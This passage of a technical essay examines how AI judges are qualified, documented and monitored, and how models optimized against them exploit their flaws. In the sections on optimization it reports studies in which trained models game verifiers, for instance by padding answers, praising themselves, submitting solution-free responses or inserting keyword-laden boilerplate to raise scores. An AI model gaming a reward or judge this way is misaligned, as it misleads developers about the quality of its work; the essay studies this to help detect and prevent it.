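The binomial distribution shows how much length matters. Suppose the pass mark is 70%, and a rater has the same chance $p$ of matching the expert score on every response, independently of the others. The chance of passing a test with $n$ responses is

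$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k \ge 0.7n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The table gives this chance for three raters:

| Test | Rater who matches 60% in the long run | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 responses | 38% | 65% | 88% |
| Two sets of 10, passing either one | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| 20 responses counted together | 25% | 61% | 91% |
| 100 responses | 2.5% | 55% | 99% |

A rater who should fail, with a long-run agreement of 60%, passes a 10-response test about 38% of the time and a 100-response test about 2.5% of the time. Allowing a second set of 10 after a failure raises the chance of passing to 62%, even though the rater may then score 20 responses in total. The ban on scores two points off would lower that figure somewhat. Even a 100-response test can't reliably classify a rater whose true agreement is exactly at the pass mark.

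AI judges can easily take much longer tests. Sunkavalli's essay audit made 110,571 requests for about $460, or less than half a cent each. Trusted human scores are harder to get, because several experts have to read each response and agree on its score. Having a judge score the same 10 responses ten times gives a more precise measurement of how it scores those 10, but it isn't equivalent to a 100-response test.

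The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but an AI judge may make the same mistake on every answer to a question. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. It made 85 errors in 1,800 marks (4.7%). If the errors were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about one percentage point. Allowing for errors that cluster by question, Zhu found a range of 2.6% to 6.9%, which is only as precise as about 370 independent marks would give. A test therefore measures the error rate more precisely when it spreads the same number of answers over more questions.

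Zhu built the answers from sentences that either met a checklist item or missed it, so the test didn't need human scores. A long test made this way takes little work, but real answers are often more ambiguous than constructed ones.

### Testing a judge against several people

A qualification test normally compares a rater's scores with scores that experts have agreed on. Many AI researchers have only separate scores from several people, who often disagree. They need to know whether the AI judge could replace one of those people without making the scores worse.

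*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests AI judges in two steps. A judge's scores must first correlate well enough with the human consensus. Its average Cohen's kappa with people must then fall within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.801. The judges that passed had average kappas from 0.781 to 0.816. A judge can therefore fail by agreeing with people unusually well. The test also becomes easier to pass when people differ more in how well they agree with others, because the larger standard deviation widens the passing range.

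#### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a more direct comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people, and the paper recommends that they score 50 to 100 responses.

The test first sets one person aside. For each response, it measures how close the judge's score and that person's score each are to the remaining people's scores. For labels, closeness is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it is the root-mean-square difference, where a smaller value means the scores are closer.

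Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo give an essay 4, 3 and 4, and the judge gives it 4. If we set Ben aside and compare his score and the judge's with the other two, the judge does better because it matches both, while Ben is a point away from each. If we set Ana aside instead, she and the judge tie because they gave the same score.

The next step counts these results over all the responses. Write $\rho^f$ for the share on which the judge does at least as well as the absent person, and $\rho^h$ for the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both. The judge beats that person if $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. A t-test decides whether the difference is significant:

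$$t = \frac{\bar{d}-\varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is $\rho^h - \rho^f$, $s$ is the standard deviation of the per-response differences, and $n$ is the number of responses. A sufficiently negative $t$ counts as a win for the judge.

The test then repeats the comparison, setting aside each of the other people in turn. Making several comparisons increases the likelihood that the judge wins one by chance, so Calderon and colleagues apply a correction that requires stronger evidence. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

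The allowance can decide the result. Suppose that, over 100 responses, the judge does better than Ben on 20, ties on 55 and does worse on 25. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.75, $\rho^h$ is 0.80 and $\bar{d}$ is 0.05. With an allowance of 0.2, $t$ is about −2.2 (p = 0.014), but with an allowance of 0.1 it is about −0.7 (p ≈ 0.23). After the correction for three people, the first result would count as a win if the judge did equally well against at least one other person. So a judge can pass even if it does worse than each person slightly more often than it does better.

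Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for replacing experts, 0.15 for other skilled people and 0.1 for crowd workers, who do small tasks online. Experts cost more, so a larger loss is acceptable when a judge replaces them. This makes sense for a research budget, but a developer working on medicine or school exams may want a smaller allowance for replacing experts.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed the test with some version of the prompt. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so the pass rates are dated, but the differences between tasks are still informative. All the models passed when rating color in photographs of skin lesions but had trouble with features of shape, such as asymmetry. No model passed the test on a set of summaries when the prompt had no examples. With four examples, two models on average beat more than half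 of the people, which Calderon and colleagues attribute to the models' scores better matching the distribution of human scores.

#### When different people score different responses

The test requires the same people to score all the responses. This is often impractical, for instance when hundreds of crowd workers each score a few responses. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a test that needs at least three human scores per response but doesn't use the raters' identities.

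Their program picks three human scores for each response and measures how well they agree, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters that corrects for chance. It then replaces one of the three scores with the judge's and measures agreement again. To allow for luck, it repeats this many times with random samples of the responses. Write $R_h$ for the agreement among three people and $R_m$ for the agreement with the judge included. The judge passes if

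$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1-R_h) > 0$$

in at least about 95% of the samples. The judge may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. For example, people scoring summaries had an agreement of 0.60, so the disagreement was 0.40 and the allowance 0.04. Replacing one person with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered agreement to 0.54, which is more than the test allows.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, judges passed the qualification test in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). The pass rate rose to 47% when a judge could pass with any of up to five prompting methods, but trying several methods also gives a poor judge more chances to pass by luck. About 100 responses were often enough to test a judge.

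Omar and colleagues checked the test on one set of images whose correct labels were known. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test becomes unreliable when people barely agree. The allowance grows with human disagreement, and in simulations a judge that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. With the older test, disagreement among people instead makes it hard for any judge to show a significant advantage.

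The results of both tests depend on who supplied the human scores. A judge that can replace one of three untrained crowd workers may still fall far short of a trained rater. If the human raters share a bias, a judge with the same bias will also do well.

### What to report about a judge

Readers can learn little from a pass unless they know exactly what was tested. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) define a judge as the combination of model version, prompt format, rubric, text generation settings, score extraction program and the system that runs the model. Changing any of these creates a new judge that needs its own evidence.

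The program that extracts the score can change the result. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of models debate which of two responses was better. Debate raised measured accuracy by up to about 32 percentage points over the first round. But the program recorded a vote for response A whenever it couldn't read a first-round answer. Because the researchers hadn't kept the original answers, they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from correcting unreadable answers.

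Usami and colleagues also show why one test isn't enough. They gave two judges 102 pairs of identical answers, and neither judge ever preferred one copy to the other. A judge that calls everything a tie would do equally well on this test. When the researchers paired the same answers with worse ones, one judge under a strict prompt picked the better answer only 59% of the time, with ties counted as mistakes.

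An overall pass can hide a weakness too. Another judge met both of the study's standards in a larger test of 485 tasks. But on the 154 tasks that required following precise instructions, it chose the better answer only 38% of the time under the strict prompt. Separate results for each type of response would have revealed this weakness.

Some statistics that seem to measure the judge mostly describe the responses. Zhu calculated KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank responses, and got 0.5223 from Haiku's marks and 0.5231 from the correct marks. If KR-20 were interpreted as the judge's reliability, an error-free judge would therefore look as unreliable as Haiku. In simulations with a constant judge error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the responses differed in quality.

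Zhu therefore recommends reporting four things:

- the number of responses and questions, and how much the responses vary
- every reliability figure next to the value that the correct marks would give
- a clear distinction between reliability figures and accuracy
- how often the judge wrongly credits or rejects each checklist item

The last of these is the most useful for repairing a judge. Haiku wrongly credited 10.4% of the missing items but rejected only 0.1% of those present, so it would pass too many answers. Five of the 130 checklist items caused 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those five. The excluded answers also matter. Haiku's output was unusable for 30 of the original 210 answers, all from three questions.

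Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer a broader list of 45 questions for anyone who uses an AI judge. The questions cover the model version and date of use, the prompt, the checks for accuracy and consistency, whether the test included difficult cases, and the plan for maintaining or retiring the judge. The list has no pass mark, but the answers give another researcher much of what they would need to repeat the test.

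### Test responses in the training data

A human rater who had already seen the qualifying set and its scores could pass without understanding the rubric. Language models learn from public text, so an AI judge could do the same if its training data included the test. It would then do better on the test than on new responses. Calderon and colleagues mention this risk for their own results, since some of the datasets they used are popular and public.

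Sunkavalli checked for leakage by giving judges the first 150 words of public essays and asking them to continue the text. A judge that had memorized these essays should reproduce them more closely than it reproduces newly generated essays. None of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection showed this pattern, though one judge became unavailable before the check.

This method can miss a lot. A model might remember something about an essay without being able to reproduce it word for word, or it might have learned from discussions of the essays or their scores. Sunkavalli therefore takes the result to mean only that no copying was detected, not that the models had never seen the essays.

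A safer test uses recent, unpublished responses. The developer also has to keep them out of the prompt and any fine-tuning data, and replace them if they become public. Each replacement needs new trusted human scores.

### When the model changes

A judge that has passed can score differently after a developer switches to a new version of the model. Sunkavalli's audit included five such switches. The table shows their effect on the Portuguese essays, which were scored out of 1,000. A positive change in the average means the new version was more lenient.

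| Change of model | Average score | QWK with human scores, 90% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five changes shifted severity by more than chance could explain. The shifts had no common direction, even within the Sonnet family, so the shift from one update doesn't help predict the next. The new version sometimes agreed less with the human scores. For the Llama models, severity moved by 71 points without a clear change in QWK, so someone who checked only QWK could have missed the shift.

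If a school had switched its AI judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students' scores would have dropped by 133 points with no change in their writing. An offset fitted to the old version wouldn't have helped. Refitting the offset for each version with 100 human-scored essays removed the false decline on average and left an error of at most about 13 points in 95% of trials.

These figures compare models with different names, all on one company's platform. They don't show how often a provider changes a model without changing its name. Some of the differences could come from the platform's software rather than the models.

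A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily more accurate either. Yang and colleagues tested how well successive releases of the MiniMax models chose the better of two responses, and found no reliable difference between releases in any of nine comparisons. The largest Qwen3 judge they tested was about 19 times the size of the smallest, but on one dataset it was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the smallest.

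#### Rescoring a fixed set of essays

A developer can detect a shift in severity by having the old and new versions of the judge score the same essays and comparing the averages. In Sunkavalli's simulations, a check with 20 essays detected four of the five changes, each with a probability of at least 86%. When nothing had changed, the check gave a false alarm about 5% of the time. It often missed the fifth change, a 19-point difference between the Opus models, which took about 100 essays to detect reliably.

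Detecting a small shift between two versions of the judge takes more than 20 essays. The differences between the versions' scores for individual essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points. Even at 47, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points, so a shift of 19 points is less than two standard errors. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 points, and the same shift is about four standard errors. The developer should therefore decide how small a shift would matter before choosing the number of essays.

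Unlike monitoring QWK, this check doesn't need human scores, because it compares the judge only with itself. Monitoring QWK was also less sensitive. With 20 essays, it detected the drop in QWK from the 133-point change 77% of the time. A drop in QWK doesn't show whether the new version is more severe or more lenient.

To compare two versions, the developer needs saved scores from the old version, because the old model may no longer be available. Sunkavalli also had each judge score the same 12 essays at the start of the study, partway through and at the end, to catch changes that the provider hadn't announced. These checks revealed that Sonnet 4 had become unavailable, but the judge's failure to answer would have shown that anyway.

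#### Adapting the human checks

Rescoring fixed essays closely resembles NAEP's trend scoring, in which current raters score old answers. An AI judge is easier to check this way than human raters are, because the old and new versions can both score every essay. Each version can also score the same essay many times without earlier scores affecting later ones, as long as each request starts afresh.

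As with NAEP's $t$ statistic, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so the developer should also compare the spread of the scores and count the essays whose scores changed by more than a set amount.

Rescoring fixed essays shows whether the judge has changed, but not whether it is accurate on current responses. Students may start writing differently, or a developer may start using the judge on a new model's answers. Checking accuracy after such changes requires validity responses taken from recent work. The judge should receive them in the same format as live responses, so that the check covers the whole process, including the program that extracts the score.

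An AI judge needs retesting mainly when the model, prompt, software or the responses it scores change, because it doesn't tire as human raters do. Regular checks are still useful when a provider can change the model without notice.

### How far a pass extends

A pass applies only to the model version, prompt and kind of response tested. After adjusting for differences in the human scoring, Sunkavalli found that the judges' severity differed between the Portuguese and English essays by −0.84 to +0.42 human standard deviations, depending on the judge. The two collections differed in language, rubric and type of essay, and the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered most. But a developer who qualified a judge on one collection could have been badly wrong about its severity on the other.

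The kind of response a judge scores can change even if the task and prompt stay the same. In reinforcement learning, training shifts the responses toward whatever the judge rewards. A judge that agrees well with people at the start can still be exploited later, because the responses that would reveal its weaknesses didn't exist when it was tested.

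## What happens when responses are optimized against the judge

Developers optimize responses against a judge in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a model writes several responses to one prompt, and a program keeps the one the judge scores highest. In reinforcement learning, developers use the judge's scores as rewards to train the model.

### Why earlier agreement may not last

An anchor set of 100 answers that a model wrote before training shows how closely the judge matches people on the model's typical answers, but it gives little information about answers the model rarely writes. If the judge greatly overrates a type of answer that makes up one in a thousand, the set has about a 90% chance of containing no answer of that type.

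Optimization favors responses that the judge overrates. A response can score high because it is good or because the judge erred in its favor, and picking the highest-scoring response selects for both. This happens even when nobody is trying to exploit the judge.

A judge's error on the anchor set therefore does not limit its error after optimization. The judge might overrate as many anchor responses as it underrates and still overrate nearly every response that selection or training produces. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

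#### Picking the best of 100

Suppose a judge's score $s$ is a response's true quality $q$ plus an error $e$, where $q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and $e$ averages zero. The correlation between score and quality is then $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, slightly higher than the correlation the best AI judges reached with a trained rater in Sunkavalli's essay audit.

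Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a response with a known score:

$$E[q \mid s] = \mu_q + (s-\mu_s)\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

When quality and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half. If a response scores above average, then on average half of the excess comes from quality and half from error.

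The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of quality, so the top score is about 3.55 standard deviations of quality above average. Half of this comes from quality and half from the judge's error, so the chosen response is about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, and the judge overrates it by about the same amount. An anchor set drawn from the same 100 responses would have shown an average error close to zero.

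In this example, selection still found a much better response than a random pick would have, though a perfect judge would have found one 2.51 standard deviations above average. Under these assumptions, the gain in quality is 2.51 times the judge's correlation with quality, so raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.71 raises the gain from 1.25 to 1.77. An anchoring method that improves the judge's ranking of ordinary responses would still help here.

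### When quality stalls or falls

Quality keeps rising in that example because the error is independent of quality and very large errors are rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens without these conditions.

If the judge's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors. As the score cutoff rises, the expected quality of responses above it then falls back to the average for all responses, provided that extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error. If errors are independent of quality, extreme errors are rare enough, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality can instead rise indefinitely.

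Errors without heavy tails can also cause trouble if they depend on response quality. If a judge scores excellent responses accurately but mediocre ones erratically, its highest scores may go mostly to mediocre responses it happened to overrate, even if its errors average zero at every level of quality.

Many AI judges score on a fixed scale, such as the 0 to 1 of a rubric reward, so their errors can't be arbitrarily large. The greater concern for them is a particular type of response that the judge overrates. Suppose the judge in the example has one extra flaw. One response in a thousand uses a style that always gets a score 10 standard deviations of quality above average, although such responses are one standard deviation worse than average. The flaw only lowers the judge's correlation with quality from 0.71 to 0.68. The table shows the average quality of the response that the judge picks,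 in standard deviations:

| Responses to choose from | Independent error only | With the overrated style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | −1.00 |

With 10 responses, the flaw hardly matters because the style rarely appears. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that a response using the style wins. With 10,000, the winner almost always uses the style and is worse than a random pick. A developer who tested selection with 10 or even 100 responses would have seen it work well.

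Gao and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall in experiments with reward models, which are models trained to output a single score. Human labels for so many responses would have been expensive, so a large reward model took the place of the people and supplied the preferences for training smaller ones. As the researchers optimized responses against a small model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the large model's score followed

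$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection moves the responses from the model's ordinary output, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the improvement wears off. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. The researchers chose the formula using selections from up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization.

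Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because expected quality would then always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that error and quality were related, since the two open reward models they tested showed no clear sign of heavy tails.

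### Why score mapping doesn't change the outcome

Score mapping preserves the order of responses or, at most, creates ties, so best-of-n selection normally picks the same response with or without it. But mapping can make the winner's reported score more accurate. In the example with 100 responses, a regression fitted to the human scores has a slope of one half, so it would convert the top score of 3.55 to 1.77, which is the response's expected quality. This correction is reliable only while high scores reflect the same quality as they did in the anchor set. A formula fitted on ordinary responses would convert the overrated style's score of 10 to about 5, although its true quality is −1.

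Reinforcement learning often removes the effect of a mapping altogether. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt and the judge scores each one. The program then compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

The result is called the advantage. Training makes responses similar to those with a positive advantage more likely, and responses similar to those with a negative advantage less likely. If every reward is replaced with $aR_i + b$, where $a$ is positive, subtracting the mean removes $b$ and dividing by the standard deviation removes $a$, so every advantage stays the same. Correcting a judge that is 150 points too severe, or one whose scores have half the spread of human scores, would therefore have no effect on training.

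A curved mapping can change the size of the advantages, but the highest-scoring response still gets the largest one. Rescaling also matters if the reward combines the judge's score with another term, such as a length penalty, because it changes their relative weight.

### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much a verifier's accuracy matters in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same.

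Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, supplied the reference scores. They applied the same rubrics to the same responses as the training judge, so a gap between the training reward and the reference score had to come from differences between the judges. A criterion counted toward the reference score only if all three judged that the response met it.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers also checked 300 test prompts for criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the last check. They calculated the share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected, giving more weight to the more important ones.

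| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| Macro-F1 with medical experts | 0.763 | 0.802 |
| Macro-F1 with science experts | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

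In medicine, GPT-4o mini's scores for the model kept rising until near the end of training. The reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then leveled off and finished at 0.36. With GPT-OSS-120B, the training reward and the reference score stayed close, and the share of rejected credits did not trend upward.

Before training, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria. The share of new credits that were rejected started much higher, at 39%, partly because of how the researchers calculated it. A criterion stops counting as new once the model reliably meets it, but a mark that flips at random between "met" and "not met" can count as new repeatedly. The rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence that the model was exploiting the verifier. The share would also rise if real improvement slowed, but the number of rejected credits grew too.

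Training with the two verifiers gave very different results, but their agreement with human experts on a separate set of answers differed much less. In medicine, their macro-F1 scores were only about four points apart. This comparison involves just two verifiers, so it can't show how much accuracy is enough.

The panel may also have rejected some new credits that were correct, since its members scored 0.794 to 0.813 against the experts, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B. Requiring all three models to reject a credit makes this less likely, but they could all make the same mistake.

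#### A check on HealthBench

HealthBench is a more independent test because physicians wrote its rubrics and GPT-4.1, a model outside the panel, graded the responses. The untrained model scored 0.214 on 1,000 HealthBench cases. Training with the weak verifier raised the score to 0.293 at step 200, but by step 450 the score had fallen to 0.277. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at the end.

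The model trained with the weak verifier therefore lost about 19% of its best gain (the paper's text gives 25%, but its table of scores doesn't support that). It still finished well above where it started, so the weak verifier's rewards were useful, but stopping at step 200 would have kept more of the gain.

Larger models exploited the weak verifier in much the same way. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, but the larger models reached higher reference scores. Each version had only one training run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary by chance.

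#### Three kinds of verifier error

The researchers collected 53,447 credits that the panel had unanimously rejected and had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three groups:

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion asks an answer to name a drug's side effects and explain when to call a doctor, and the verifier credits an answer that does only one of these.
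- **Unstated content (35%).** The criterion asks for a warning against driving, and the verifier infers it from a remark that the drug causes drowsiness.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The criterion asks for a particular dose limit, and the verifier credits a general comment about taking the drug carefully.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The model seems to have learned to produce more responses that triggered the verifier's existing errors, rather than responses that caused entirely new kinds of error.

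#### A sign of when to stop

The training reward did not show that the reference score had stopped improving. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the model's probability of writing those answers with and without the rubric. The difference should shrink as the model learns what good answers contain.

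In all four main runs, this measure followed the reference score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. It also showed that the model was capable of better answers than it was giving when the weak verifier's runs leveled off. In medicine, the untrained model had a reference score of 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the highest score the trained model reached without seeing it.

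### A more accurate judge isn't always harder to exploit

Mahmoud and colleagues' more accurate verifier held up better, but in a mathematics experiment, the more accurate judge in one pair held up worse. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small Qwen model with rewards from judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. Some judges would also accept certain responses that contained no solution.

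One judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the model's ordinary answers, and another had 93.3%. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one run. Across the main experiment's four core judges, accuracy before training did not predict where exploitation would occur.

Multiplying how often the model produced a type of empty response by how often the judge accepted it better predicted which type the model would exploit first. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the model first exploited the type with the highest product. In only six of those runs was this also the type the judge accepted most often. A glaring flaw in the judge may do no harm in training if the model never writes a response that triggers it, so testing the judge alone isn't enough.

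Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. This follows from how GRPO calculates advantages, which gives a wrongly accepted response the most influence when good responses are rare. Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of an accepted response in a group of eight as $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$, where $q$ is the share of responses the judge accepts. If the judge accepts one empty response and rejects seven failed attempts, the empty response has an advantage of 2.5. If five of the other seven responses are correct and the judge accepts them too, the empty response's advantage is only 0.5.

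The model almost never wrote empty responses on its own, so the researchers first trained it on examples that included them. Without those examples, it did not exploit any judge in 300 steps. The experiment shows which flaw a model finds first, but not how often models find such flaws in normal training.

A judge's measured accuracy may also be too high before any training begins. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt was tuned until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched them only 51.9% of the time. In the same project, a program revised another model's prompt to raise the scores it received from a judge. After finding that the judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, the program had the model begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them, which raised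 the scores without improving the explanations.

### Judges with known biases

In ordinary training, a judge may have many biases at once, and it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding one known bias at a time. One judge scored each response against its rubric from 0 to 1, and a second judge looked only for a particular feature. If the feature was present, the reward rose by 0.5:

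$$\text{training reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times \text{feature present}$$

The features were certain words, a polite or reassuring tone, praise of the response itself, and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two collections of prompts, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. They used the rubric score as the reference. To check it, two of the researchers scored responses from 24 training steps, and the rubric score differed from theirs by 0.095 on average.

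The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The training reward kept rising, while the rubric score leveled off or fell. The model did not learn to exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, probably because it rarely produced those features there.

The researchers considered exploitation to have started at the step when the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones and below 1 if it was less common.

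| Prompts | Bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

The model took longest to exploit features that were more common in poor responses. At first, using such a feature tended to go with a lower rubric score, which offset some of the bonus. Six runs can't establish an exact relationship, but the pattern suggests a weakness in anchor sets. A judge's preference for a feature common in poor responses should visibly lower its agreement with people. The biases that the model exploited early were preferences for features equally common in good and poor responses. These lower agreement less, so an anchor set is less likely to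 reveal them.

A larger bonus also made exploitation start earlier. On HealthBench, the model began exploiting the word bias at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. The format bias spread slowly whatever the size of the bonus. Even when asked directly for that format, the untrained model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

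Wang and colleagues then tested the trained models on benchmarks for the same kind of task. The first column shows IFBench scores for models trained on VerInstruct. IFBench is an instruction-following benchmark. The second column shows scores for models trained on HealthBench prompts.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
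| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Format | 27.3 | – |
| Tone | – | 43.2 |

Every biased judge produced a worse model than the unbiased one did. On IFBench, all three exploited biases left the model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, only self-praise did, and training with the other two brought little improvement. Some of the damage didn't show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses an AI judge. The model trained with the self-praise bias on VerInstruct scored 10.5 there, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the same features as the biased judge.

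These biases were artificial, and they were strong because the bonus was worth half the rubric scale. The experiment shows how a model finds and exploits an existing bias, but the losses in real training could be smaller or larger.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A perfect verifier could still reward bad responses if the rubric doesn't cover everything that matters. To separate this problem from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's medical answers with those of the model trained by the strong verifier. The three panel models judged the answers to 500 prompts twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

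With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The same models made both sets of judgments, so the reversal came from the instructions they received. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
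| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. About 90% of their weight was on content, disclaimers or style features that should be present, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors and other faults. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. A longer answer has more chances to include something the rubrics reward, and they deducted little for padding.

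Longer answers also contained more incorrect claims. Among a model's answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for included content tended to make more claims and more incorrect ones, but the share of incorrect claims hardly changed. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't test whether a more balanced rubric would have prevented the problem.

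Better verification helped but didn't solve it. In medicine, the drop in the overall rating was 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it was 1.65 and 0.31. (These figures come from GPT-5.4 alone.)

The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either, because they were instructed to rate conciseness, count false claims carefully and prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors. No person compared the answers, so the study doesn't show which model patients or doctors would prefer. It does show that a model's rubric score can improve while its answers get worse by other reasonable standards.

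### Which errors exemplars could reduce

Better exemplars could plausibly reduce verifier errors, because those errors come from misapplying criteria already in the rubric. An exemplar might be a response that meets only half of a two-part criterion, with the agreed mark of "not met" and a note explaining why. NAEP trainers do something similar when they build a calibration set around a mistake their raters keep making. The mix of verifier errors hardly changed during training, so exemplars from early in a run might still be useful later.

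Mahmoud and colleagues used a grading prompt that instructed verifiers to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it, but the most common error was still to accept one part and overlook another. The prompt included some short examples, but none showed a response that met only part of a criterion.

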